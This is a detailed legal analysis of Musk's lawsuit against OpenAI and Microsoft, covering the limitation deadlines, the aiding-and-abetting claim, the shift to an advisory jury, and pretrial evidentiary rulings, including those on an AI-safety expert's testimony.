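Musk's best document is a March 2019 message in which Altman told him that OpenAI had created the capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, and raised a first round of money, in a way that made clear to all investors "that they should never expect a profit". Altman may have meant only that the investment was risky, but Musk could have taken the message to mean that OpenAI LP was barely a business. At summary judgment, the judge had to prefer the reading that helped Musk.

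The complaint about hidden facts is only partly right, because OpenAI's announcement disclosed the first-round cap and the move of most of the staff, but not the total cap or the transfer of intellectual property. Musk's strongest point is that the announcement left out the intellectual property transfer, because a donor could reasonably accept a for-profit arm beside a charity and still object if the charity gave that arm nearly everything it had developed.

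But Musk does not say that he discovered the transfer in 2023. According to FindLaw, he testified that he drew his conclusion from the size of Microsoft's investment, because Microsoft would not put in $10 billion without expecting a substantial return. That reasoning is sensible, but much of it applied equally to the $1 billion investment Microsoft announced in July 2019. If the size of a public investment was enough to alert him in 2023, the facts OpenAI withheld in 2019 are a weaker excuse for his delay in suing.

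FindLaw also reported that Musk dated his realisation to 2022, while the deal was in preparation, but his date in the January ruling was 2023. The difference would not affect the fraud or trust claims, but it could affect the unjust enrichment claim, which would have been late if he had discovered the change before 5 August 2022. Musk had otherwise committed himself to 2023. In March 2026 he wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's social media posts from 2024 to show that he had no reason to discover the change sooner. The judge refused, partly because Musk had already said that in 2023 he concluded OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and hired lawyers to investigate.

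At trial Musk also argued that the earlier deals had not wronged him. He said he had no problem with Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion in March 2021. His lawyer Steven Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color", Piedmont Exedra reported. This argument differs from late discovery because if OpenAI first broke the trust in 2023, the deadline could not have started earlier, whatever Musk knew about the for-profit arm.

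That argument fits the trust claim much better than the fraud claim. A trustee can behave properly for years and then break the trust. But in the fraud claim, the wrong was the false assurance given in 2017 or early 2018, and a deal made five years later could only be evidence that the assurance had been false. For the fraud claim to be timely, Musk still had to show that he discovered the fraud late.

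The terms of the 2023 deal give his argument some support. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that, in his view, the investment removed OpenAI's profit caps. According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, however, Microsoft could receive up to $60 billion, a limit that would rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025. The initial limit was lower relative to the money invested than in 2019, when Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its $1 billion. But at that growth rate the limit would double in about four years, so it might never restrain Microsoft's profits very much.

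### Why the judge left the question to a jury

Gonzalez Rogers had already declined once to rule that Musk brought the fraud claim too late. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that the limitations period began when Altman disclosed the for-profit company in 2019. In May 2025 she replied that Altman's email did not concern OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit at the centre of the alleged promises, and that she could not decide the issue on the existing record.

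That reasoning helps Musk. He says that Altman and Brockman promised to keep the nonprofit, and in March 2019 the nonprofit still existed and controlled the partnership, so news of a subsidiary did not necessarily show that the promise had been false. The argument is less convincing to someone who knows that the nonprofit moved its staff and technology into that subsidiary, but there is no evidence that Altman told Musk about the technology transfer.

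By January 2026 the judge had the documents and depositions, and she relied mainly on the standard for summary judgment. She quoted *SEC v. Seaboard*, a 1982 Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that notice of fraud is a question for whoever decides the facts at trial. A party that wants a judge to settle it earlier therefore has an "extremely difficult burden". OpenAI could win on the elements of fraud by showing that Musk had no evidence, but to win on notice it had to show that the evidence left nothing for a jury to dispute.

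Both sides agreed that Altman had sent the emails, but they disputed what Musk should have understood from them. OpenAI said the emails fully described the new company, while Musk said they reassured him and left out the important parts. Gonzalez Rogers found that these "competing narratives" left a genuine dispute about when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged fraud.

Her conclusion is defensible under such a demanding standard, but her explanation is thin. She repeated Musk's claim that he had not discovered the "true extent" of the fraud until 2023 without asking whether the law required him to know its extent. It did not under *Vera*, which she did not discuss. The appeal court in that case also upheld summary judgment against a plaintiff who had reason to be suspicious, so the burden can be met.

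Each side's evidence on timing tended to undermine its account of the merits, though its positions were not strictly contradictory. OpenAI had to deny any wrongdoing while arguing that Musk should have noticed the alleged wrong by 2019. Musk had to argue that OpenAI's turn towards profit was a plain betrayal, but that he could not have recognised it for almost four years, even though he was a co-founder and had the announcement in his inbox.

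### The last payment and the unjust enrichment claim

OpenAI's argument on unjust enrichment was simpler. It cited a 2018 federal trial court decision, *Wu v. Sunrider*, for the rule that a claim over payments arises no later than the last payment. Musk made his last payment on 14 September 2020, so under that rule the two-year limit for suing would have expired in September 2022.

The rule makes sense for a customer who pays for something worthless, because the seller's enrichment is unjust as soon as it takes the money. It fits Musk's theory poorly. He said that OpenAI had accepted his money on an understanding it later abandoned, and if so, keeping the money became unjust only then. If a charity honoured a donor's terms for three years after the last gift and then broke them, the donor's time to sue under OpenAI's rule would have run out a year before the breach.

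Gonzalez Rogers applied the discovery rule instead of making this point. She cited the California Supreme Court's decision in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013) and noted Musk's position that he had no reason to know of the claim until OpenAI announced the $10 billion deal. "If so, the claim survives," she wrote, and she found a genuine dispute about whether he had reason to know earlier.

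### The September 2020 post

In assessing what Musk knew and whether he sued in time, Judge Gonzalez Rogers left out what may be the best evidence against him. In September 2020, responding to reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that this looked like "the opposite of open" and called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft". She did quote both remarks in her account of the facts, where she observed that Musk "appeared to track" the two companies' relationship.

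The explanation is probably how the post reached her. She cited it from the exhibits that Musk's lawyers filed against Microsoft, where it helped to show that Microsoft knew about his objections. Her summary of OpenAI's argument on timing lists the Tesla proposal, the term sheet, the draft announcement and the $1 billion investment, but not the post, and a judge does not have to make a party's argument for it.

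The post is awkward for Musk because it touches both conditions he says he attached to his gifts. "The opposite of open" is a complaint about open source, and a charity "captured" by a large company is hardly an independent nonprofit. He wrote it nearly eleven months before the cut-off for the three-year claims. Musk could reply that he was criticising one licence, and that thinking OpenAI had lost its independence in 2020 is different from thinking that Altman had lied to him in 2017. That is a reasonable answer on fraud but a much weaker one on the trust claim, which requires no lie. A former co-chair who believed that a company had captured his charity had good reason to ask how.

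Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen repeatedly cited the post at trial and argued that Musk had known enough in 2020 to sue. A three-year limit starting in September 2020 would have expired in September 2023, more than a year before Musk added Microsoft to the case.

### The deadline for the trust claim

The January ruling did not test the defence that later defeated the charitable trust claim. In its motion, OpenAI argued that the fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment claims were too late. Against the trust claim it argued only that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers addressed those two arguments and did not consider when the deadline for the trust claim had started. (She did not rule separately on the deadline for constructive fraud either, although OpenAI had raised it.)

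In January, the judge applied a three-year limitations period to fraud. Daily Journal's account of the verdict instead says she denied summary judgment because Musk's version of events brought his claims within the three-year period for charitable trust.

When OpenAI answered the trust claim in April 2025, it listed the statute of limitations as its sixth defence, after laches, a separate defence based on unreasonable delay. By that summer it had raised 55 defences to the amended complaint, and on 29 July the judge struck out 16 of them. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reported that these included the argument that Musk had filed too late. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike* (2025) identifies the defences only by number, and Law360 may have been describing laches. In any case,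 the judge considered the statute of limitations in January without suggesting that OpenAI had lost the right to rely on it.

OpenAI would probably not have won summary judgment by raising the deadline against the trust claim. It would have relied on the same emails, which Gonzalez Rogers had just found open to two readings, and Musk could also have argued that OpenAI did not break the trust until 2023. But to rule on the deadline, she would have had to say what could count as the breach. If it was the transfer of the nonprofit's staff and technology after March 2019, Musk needed the discovery rule to make his claim timely. If it was the 2023 deal with Microsoft, he had sued in time even if he had known about every earlier step.

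## The claims against Microsoft

Microsoft invested in OpenAI's for-profit side four times. The third investment was the $10 billion deal that Musk says opened his eyes in 2023. The *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that Microsoft also joined OpenAI's leaders in setting up "an opaque web of for-profit OpenAI affiliates", and that the affiliates' only value came from the charity's intellectual property, employees and relationships.

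Two of Musk's three phase-one claims against Microsoft ended in January, for reasons largely unrelated to the company's conduct. The third, aiding and abetting, depended on what Microsoft's executives knew.

### The investments and the terms that came with them

The sums and limits below come from the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which gives no limit for the last investment.

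| Date | Investment | Most that Microsoft could take out | Limit as a multiple of the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |
| Late 2024 | $750 million | Not given | Not given |

The first investment came with a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement, which both the nonprofit and OpenAI LP signed. Microsoft agreed to build a supercomputer for training their models and became the only cloud computing supplier to both. It also received an exclusive licence to commercialise one of the models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. The parties amended the agreement in 2021 and 2023, each time giving Microsoft more supercomputing work and wider rights to the technology.

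The licence may matter as much to Musk's case as the money. He says he donated on condition that OpenAI would be open source, yet the charity itself signed a contract that kept a model closed. OpenAI could argue that its certificate of incorporation promised open source only "when applicable", and that one model for one year is a modest exception, but the later amendments weaken that argument.

Microsoft also gained a say in how OpenAI was organised. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 on "Major Decisions", such as changes to the company's structure, a merger or a dissolution. These needed approval from limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block any of them alone. GeekWire also reported that Michael Wetter, who works on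 corporate deals at Microsoft, testified at the trial that Microsoft's share of the capital had once reached 98 percent and that the company had never rejected a request. Musk's lawyers called this control, but Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, and its right to block changes did not let it order them.

### Interference with contract

To prove interference with a contract, Musk had to show that he had a valid contract with OpenAI, that Microsoft knew of it and acted deliberately to bring about a breach, that a breach or disruption followed, and that this harmed him. Because his own contract claims were no longer in the case, he could not prove the first element. Microsoft made this point in a footnote to its motion. Gonzalez Rogers disposed of the claim in a short paragraph and did not have to consider whether Microsoft knew of any contract.

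### Unjust enrichment

Musk's unjust enrichment claim survived against OpenAI because OpenAI, unlike Microsoft, had received his money. His donations went through intermediaries to the nonprofit, which moved its technology into OpenAI LP. Microsoft then paid for an interest in OpenAI LP and a licence to the technology. Any benefit Microsoft got from his gifts was therefore indirect and came through contracts with parties other than Musk.

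The judge relied on *Roadrunner Intermodal Services v. T.G.S. Transportation*, a 2021 federal trial court decision that allows this claim only if the defendant obtained a benefit from the plaintiff. Musk cited no evidence that Microsoft had obtained anything directly from him. He also had no separate reason why it would be unjust for Microsoft to keep what it had.

The judge ended the claim because it sought the same relief as the one for aiding and abetting, but she left the remedy available. In *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners* (2014), the California Court of Appeal held that someone who aids a breach of fiduciary duty may have to give up the resulting gains. Musk could therefore still ask for Microsoft's profits, which his expert had to estimate. Microsoft objected that he could not seek this kind of remedy in federal court if ordinary damages would compensate him, but she declined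 to decide the point.

Losing the separate unjust enrichment claim in January may still have made it harder for Musk to hold Microsoft liable. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong, but he had argued that unjust enrichment required only constructive knowledge, meaning that Microsoft should have known of the wrong even if it did not. Gonzalez Rogers did not say whether he was right. If he was, the separate claim would have let a jury hold Microsoft liable for unjust enrichment even if it found that Microsoft did not actually know.

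### What aiding and abetting requires

Under *Casey v. U.S. Bank*, a 2005 California appellate decision, a defendant is liable for aiding and abetting if it knows that another person's conduct is a breach of duty and gives that person substantial help or encouragement. In its motion, Microsoft disputed only the knowledge requirement, not whether the billions of dollars and the supercomputer it provided were substantial help.

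Microsoft said that it had never intended to assist a breach. The judge replied in a footnote that the law does not separately require intent. A defendant must mean to do the acts that help, and no one suggested that Microsoft's investment was unintentional.

*Casey* requires knowledge of "the specific primary wrong", so general unease about the other party is not enough. If a bank moves money for a trustee its staff distrust, and the trustee turns out to be stealing from the trust, the bank is liable only if it knew about the stealing. Gonzalez Rogers quoted a 2014 federal decision, *AngioScore v. TriReme Medical*, under which "a hunch that something fishy was going on" is insufficient.

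But people seldom write down that they are helping with a breach of trust, so the law lets a jury infer actual knowledge from circumstances, including evidence that the defendant must have known.

The specific wrong in Musk's case was OpenAI's alleged breach of a trust created by his gifts. Microsoft knew that OpenAI had started as a charity and was taking investors' money, but a charity can lawfully own a business, so knowing this did not amount to knowing of a breach. The difficult part for Musk was showing that Microsoft knew OpenAI had obligations to donors that prohibited what OpenAI was doing.

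### What Microsoft's executives wrote

Microsoft could hardly deny knowing who Musk was or that he had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent OpenAI's founding announcement to colleagues the day after it appeared. An internal slide deck from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. In June 2017, according to GeekWire, Musk asked Nadella for a large expansion of the computing power that Microsoft was supplying to OpenAI.

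Musk's best document is an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, dated 7 March 2018, about two weeks after Musk left OpenAI's board. Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in hardware and services for training AI. Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine they had paid for "an open effort" to gather talent so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

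The email is valuable because Scott's two objections, that the new venture would be closed and for profit, match the two conditions Musk says he attached to his gifts. Scott apparently worked out those conditions without anyone telling him. The email also predates all of Microsoft's investments, so it is relevant to each of them.

It has weaknesses as proof of actual knowledge, though. Scott wrote "I wonder" and "I can't imagine", which suggests uncertainty. He was guessing at what donors believed "ideologically", not describing terms they had set. He was also reacting to a hardware venture, a year before OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the "I wonder" sentence in her account of the facts but left it out when she listed the evidence of knowledge, and the remaining sentence looks more certain without it.

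According to GeekWire, Scott testified at the trial in May that he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue such plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, not Musk. Later in 2018 he learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's for-profit arm. That would have settled any worry about Hoffman, but not any about the other donors, and Scott's email had used the plural. He also testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI released its work as open source. Musk's lawyer then showed him an earlier email in which Microsoft's chief scientist said OpenAI had been sharing its work openly "per their basic tenet", and Scott confirmed that he had received it.

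The next piece of evidence is a set of notes from an October 2020 meeting between Microsoft executives, a month after Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. According to the notes, the executives were wary of being "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The judge took the missing object to be "presumably" OpenAI. The notes also record Nadella saying that Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

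The notes show that Microsoft knew Musk objected and took him seriously, but they are too terse to show why. GeekWire understood the executives to be discussing a perception that Microsoft owned OpenAI, which would make this a conversation about public relations. Musk reads the notes as showing that the executives believed Microsoft did own OpenAI and expected trouble. A jury could have accepted either reading.

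Microsoft later used the same post to argue that Musk had known enough to sue in 2020. That argument is legally consistent with Microsoft's position that it knew of no wrong, though somewhat awkward because Microsoft had discussed his complaint. A plaintiff's deadline to sue can start once he suspects a wrong, but an alleged accomplice is liable only if it actually knew of one.

In February 2022 Altman told Microsoft about plans to restructure OpenAI, because having a nonprofit in control was causing difficulties as it became "a more commercial effort". One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a term from tax law: a charity can lose its exemption if it serves private interests instead of the public. Musk could argue that OpenAI itself had told Microsoft that the arrangement might be enriching private parties through a charity,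 and that OpenAI's solution was to remove the charity from control. Microsoft could reply that OpenAI was trying to stay within the tax rules. The plans also came too late to show what Microsoft knew when it invested in 2019 and 2021, so they are mainly relevant to the $10 billion investment that followed eleven months later.

The judge left out two other documents that GeekWire describes. In July 2019 Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that OpenAI's profit cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Hood's email supports Musk's description of the cap as "illusory", and Altman's message is an unusual one for the head of a charity to send an investor, but neither executive mentions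 a promise to a donor.

### Microsoft's evidence that it did not know

Microsoft replied that nobody had told it about any duties to Musk. No witness had testified in a deposition that they told anyone at Microsoft about such duties. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him. In the contracts for Microsoft's 2019, 2021 and 2023 investments, OpenAI warranted that it was not breaching any obligation to a third party.

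Gonzalez Rogers wrote that this evidence "only contradicts Musk's articulation" and "does not vitiate" the facts on his side. By analogy, a dealer who buys watches in a car park at a tenth of their value may truthfully say that nobody mentioned theft, and may even have a signed note from the seller claiming to own them. A jury could still decide from the price and the place that the dealer knew the watches were stolen. The dealer's statement and the note support the defence, but they do not remove the evidence against it, and a judge may not weigh the two at summary judgment.

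The warranties are probably the stronger half of Microsoft's case. A buyer who has been told in writing that there are no competing obligations has some reason to believe it. Still, the warranties came from the organisation that Musk accused of the breach, and large companies routinely ask for such clauses whether or not they suspect a problem.

The judge called Musk's evidence "considerable", which seems generous, because none of the documents she listed mentions a condition on anyone's gift. She partly addressed this by describing the alleged breach as one of duties to "OpenAI's donors, including Musk", which is broader than a breach of conditions Musk himself had set. Her ruling on the trust claim helps explain this approach, since she had held there that a donor's condition may simply repeat the charity's existing mission. If so, anyone who knew OpenAI's mission knew the content of Musk's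 conditions, and Microsoft's own slide deck had described that mission. Microsoft would still have had to know that the mission bound OpenAI as a term of Musk's gifts, and Musk could support that only by inference. A different judge might have granted Microsoft's motion without misapplying *Casey*.

Microsoft made much the same defence at trial. Its lawyer Jay Jurata said in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that the company had done "extensive diligence that never located any conditions". Wetter testified to the same effect. Under cross-examination, however, Scott did not know whether Microsoft's lawyers had checked for compliance with nonprofit law. A failure to check would have helped Musk under the lower standard he had lost in January, but much less under the one that remained, because a company that did not look may really not have known.

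### Why the claim depended on the charitable trust

The January ruling calls the claim aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty. By April, OpenAI was calling it aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, which is accurate because, as with constructive fraud, the trust was the only possible source of OpenAI's duty to Musk. If his gifts had created no trust, OpenAI owed him no such duty, and Microsoft could not have helped to breach it. Even if Musk had won on the trust, he would still have had to prove what Microsoft knew to hold it liable.

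The trust claim failed because it was filed too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the jurors did not reach whether Microsoft had aided a breach, and that Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim against Microsoft orally. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* explained that she dismissed it because it could not succeed without the trust claim.

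A finding that Musk sued OpenAI too late does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises, so in principle OpenAI could still have breached them with Microsoft's help. The verdict form also gave Microsoft a separate, later cut-off, in November 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026).

However, the claim seems unlikely to have survived, given the dates. The jury's finding meant that Musk knew or should have known of the alleged breach of trust before 5 August 2021, three months before the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft. He could only have argued that he did not yet know of Microsoft's part in it. That argument had some support, since the companies kept the March 2021 investment private until January 2023, GeekWire reported, and Scott's email was internal. But Microsoft had announced its first billion-dollar investment in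 2019, and by September 2020 Musk was saying publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI.

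## The questions for the jury and the questions for the judge

In January, Gonzalez Rogers sent five claims to trial without listing the questions for the jurors. Readers can infer most of them from the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, because she usually named the fact that the two sides still disputed. Musk had withdrawn two of the claims by the time the trial opened on 27 April.

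| Claim | Facts in dispute after the January ruling | Position on 27 April |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Did Musk give on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source? | Still in the case |
| Fraud | Did Altman and Brockman mislead him in late 2017 and early 2018 about keeping the nonprofit? Did he rely on what they told him, and was that reasonable? Did he know of the alleged fraud, or have reason to know, before August 2021? | Musk had withdrawn it |
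| Constructive fraud | Did his gifts create a trust, and with it a duty of loyalty to him? Did he rely on what OpenAI did or left unsaid? | Musk had withdrawn it |
| Unjust enrichment | Did OpenAI break an implied agreement about the use of his money? Did he have reason to know before August 2022? | Still in the case |
| Aiding and abetting (Microsoft) | Did Microsoft actually know that OpenAI was breaching a duty to its donors, including Musk? | Still in the case |

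The table leaves out some things Musk also had to prove. OpenAI never asked for summary judgment on the ground that it had kept to the terms of any trust. So the judge sent the main question in the public argument, whether OpenAI broke its promises to its donors, to trial without ruling on the strength of the evidence.

The jurors would not decide standing, which the judge had already decided in Musk's favour. None of the questions for the jury would let a juror act on the view that only the attorney general should police charities.

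### How the fraud claims left the case

For most of the spring, fraud looked central to the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) reported in March that jurors would decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied about their intentions when Musk "initially donated" his $38 million. The January ruling had examined later statements, made after he had given most of the money. In a court filing about remedies on 7 April, Musk's lawyers still listed fraud among the wrongs "at the heart of this case". On 24 April, the last working day before jury selection, Musk dropped both fraud claims.

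Musk dropped his two fraud claims before trial, though some reports wrongly say that the judge threw them out. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reports that she agreed to his request to "streamline" the case. She had held in January that both claims were strong enough to go to trial, and she did not reverse that ruling.

Musk's stated reason is believable. The trust claim did not require him to prove what Altman and Brockman had privately intended, or that he had relied on them. Constructive fraud added little, since it depended on the same trust. He also did not need the fraud claims to get the orders he wanted, because his lawyers planned to ask for the same orders whichever claim succeeded. Each side had a fixed number of hours in court, so time spent on fraud would have left less for everything else.

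But without a fraud claim, a finding that Musk's gifts had created no trust would have left him with only unjust enrichment, the claim with the shortest deadline.

The jurors no longer had to decide whether Altman or Brockman had defrauded Musk, but they still heard a good deal about the two men's honesty. According to Local News Matters' *In the hands of humans*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo portrayed Altman as a liar who had repeatedly deceived his board and co-founders, and said that Brockman had used talk of the mission to hide his financial ambitions. Those arguments now bore on which witnesses to believe.

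Mekelburg and Burnson's count of two remaining claims leaves out the one against Microsoft, which also went to trial.

### Why the jury became advisory

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in civil cases of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear. Those courts mostly awarded money for harm done. Separate courts of equity, which sat without juries, enforced trusts and could order people to do things or stop doing them. Federal courts merged the two systems long ago but still use the old division to decide which claims carry a right to a jury. A plaintiff who wants damages for a broken contract can usually insist on a jury, while one who wants an injunction, or the removal of a trustee, has to persuade a judge.

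Disgorgement, an order to hand over profits made from a wrong, is harder to assign to judge or jury because it involves money but does not measure the plaintiff's loss. In a copyright case, *Rearden LLC et al v. The Walt Disney Company et al*, a judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treated it as equitable. The plaintiff therefore had no right to a jury on its claim to Disney's profits, but the judge agreed to use an advisory jury.

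Rule 39(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge try any issue with an advisory jury when nobody has a right to a jury on that issue, whether or not a party asks. If the parties consent, the judge may instead make the jury's verdict binding, as in an ordinary jury trial. After an advisory verdict, the judge must still find the facts and state the legal conclusions.

Musk's case moved towards equitable remedies in stages. In January his lawyers told the court that after a verdict in his favour they would ask the judge for an injunction and other equitable orders. At the pretrial conference on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers said that any damages figure from the jury would probably be advisory, Bloomberg Government reported, so she still expected the jurors to produce one. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, filed on 7 April, Musk (2026) said that he would seek nothing for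 himself. He wanted orders changing how OpenAI was run and who ran it, and wanted the defendants' gains to go to the OpenAI charity. That left very little for which he could demand a jury.

Unjust enrichment might have been hard to assign to either judge or jury, since common-law courts also heard some claims for the return of money. The judge did not have to settle the question, because all the parties agreed on the jury's role. In a joint filing on 16 April, they accepted her proposal to separate liability from remedies and agreed that the jury should sit "on an advisory basis for all counts", according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026). *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* (Berg, 2026) also describes the plan as the judge's.

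In that filing, the parties agreed to an advisory jury on every claim, eight days before Musk dropped his fraud claims. Dropping them was therefore not what made the jury advisory, even though a claim for fraud damages ordinarily carries a right to a jury.

Gonzalez Rogers made the split official late on Friday 17 April, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). This reversed *Pretrial Order No. 1*, in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California had said a month earlier that it "will not bifurcate the trial". *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that, on the day she split the trial, Gonzalez Rogers also criticised both sides for changing their positions and doubted whether she had the authority to grant what Musk was asking for.

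### Who decided what

Under the new arrangement, the jury would advise on liability, including whether Musk had sued in time. The judge would make the final decision on liability and decide remedies alone. MLex, summarizing the joint filing, reports that the jury would also advise on remedies, but the sentence it quotes covers only "the liability phase", and both Daily Journal and Local News Matters report that the judge kept the decision on remedies for herself.

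Both parts of the trial belonged to the phase one that Gonzalez Rogers created in April 2025, although Local News Matters calls them "phase one" and "phase two."

Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported that the judge would start hearing arguments on remedies on 18 May, without the jurors present, on the day they began to deliberate. Starting before the verdict would save time if Musk won, but the hearing would be wasted if he lost.

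The split also made one expected jury question less important. In March the judge had written that jurors would decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused the harm Musk alleged. Their answer would have helped determine how much Microsoft should give up, but the judge would now decide that amount herself.

An advisory verdict is in principle much weaker than an ordinary one. A judge can overturn a binding verdict on the facts only in narrow circumstances, such as when no reasonable jury could have reached it. Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected this one because she read the evidence differently. But she had indicated that she would probably follow it, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that she said after the verdict, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict." That is slightly at odds with a judge's duty to find the facts independently, although she had heard the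 same witnesses and gave her own view of the evidence when she accepted the result.

Advisory juries are rare, and the judge's findings are the ones that count on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University who studies juries, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that using a jury helps make the outcome legitimate, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

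### What the jurors could hear

Gonzalez Rogers settled most of the disputes about evidence on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled mainly on motions in limine, requests to exclude evidence before anyone offers it to the jury. She still expected a single trial that would include the fraud claims.

Neither California's nor Delaware's attorney general had objected to OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, and OpenAI wanted the jurors to know. Gonzalez Rogers let its witnesses say that the restructuring had involved negotiations with the two offices, but not give the outcome, the details or anything from the offices' reports. The press releases were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that a party offers as proof that they are true. California's agreement with OpenAI had, by its own terms, "no impact on any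 other case". Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers would have had no one to cross-examine.

Keeping out the two regulators' decisions helped Musk, because jurors might well have treated them as settling the whole case. The exclusion was also fair, since not objecting to a restructuring in 2025 did not amount to finding that OpenAI had honoured the terms of gifts made before 2021. But a juror who heard about the negotiations and knew that the restructuring had gone ahead could probably guess how they had ended.

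**Stuart Russell on the risks of AI.** Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years. Russell offered four opinions, and the judge admitted three of them:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI presents substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society.
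- Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.

The judge excluded Russell's opinion that AI's risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if not adequately addressed. His report cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt those figures. An expert may not simply repeat what others have said outside court. The judge also thought that unsupported probabilities of extinction would prejudice the jury more than inform it. She did not rule that the fear of catastrophe was unreasonable.

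OpenAI had objected to all four opinions, partly because Russell had not examined OpenAI's safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the opinions could still help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. The link seems rather weak, because evidence that AI is dangerous helps explain why the founders wanted a nonprofit but does little to show what Musk and OpenAI agreed to.

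She was stricter once the trial began. Law360 reported that she repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety or arguing about it at length. When some jurors submitted written questions about safety, she refused to let the lawyers respond. Outside the jury's presence, she said there might one day be a trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about his AI company xAI's business and competitive practices, its chatbot Grok, and the February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She mostly refused, calling his involvement in xAI "highly relevant", particularly the company's corporate structure and how far it competed with OpenAI, because his credibility and financial incentives were directly at issue. But she said the lawyers could not turn the proceedings into a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles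 of incorporation.

OpenAI could therefore point out to the jury that Musk had founded a for-profit AI company of his own, xAI. This bears on why he sued when he did, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misused charitable gifts, since nobody gave xAI money on the understanding that it was a charity.

OpenAI wanted to ask Musk about ketamine, arguing that the drug might have affected his memory of the 2017 negotiations. The judge refused because the company could point to no other evidence that he had used it or of how it would have affected him. She allowed questions about his trip that year to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. OpenAI's lawyers said that "a lot of significant communications" took place while he was there, so the trip was relevant to how much attention he had been paying. She also allowed evidence of his relationship with Shivon Zilis, which his own lawyer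 described as "at times" romantic, because it bore on Zilis's credibility as a witness and her role in carrying messages between him and OpenAI. His political activities were relevant to the extent that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors. She warned OpenAI's lawyers not to dwell on any of this.

OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned, and the law firm WilmerHale later investigated the episode. OpenAI's witnesses were allowed to tell the jurors that the company had consulted lawyers about it, but not that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The jurors therefore heard about the dismissal, which helped Musk attack Altman's honesty, but not about the independent investigation OpenAI would have cited in reply.

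Musk could not use a *Wall Street Journal* article about the same episode, even through a former director who had answered questions about it in a deposition, because the article was hearsay and its author was not a witness. His lawyers could, however, use deposition testimony from two other former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, about an article in *The Economist*, which the two had written themselves.

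All these rulings were provisional. If one side opened the door by raising a subject, the other could ask the judge to reconsider, but only away from the jury. The lawyers could also use excluded material to challenge a witness's truthfulness if they discussed it with the judge first.

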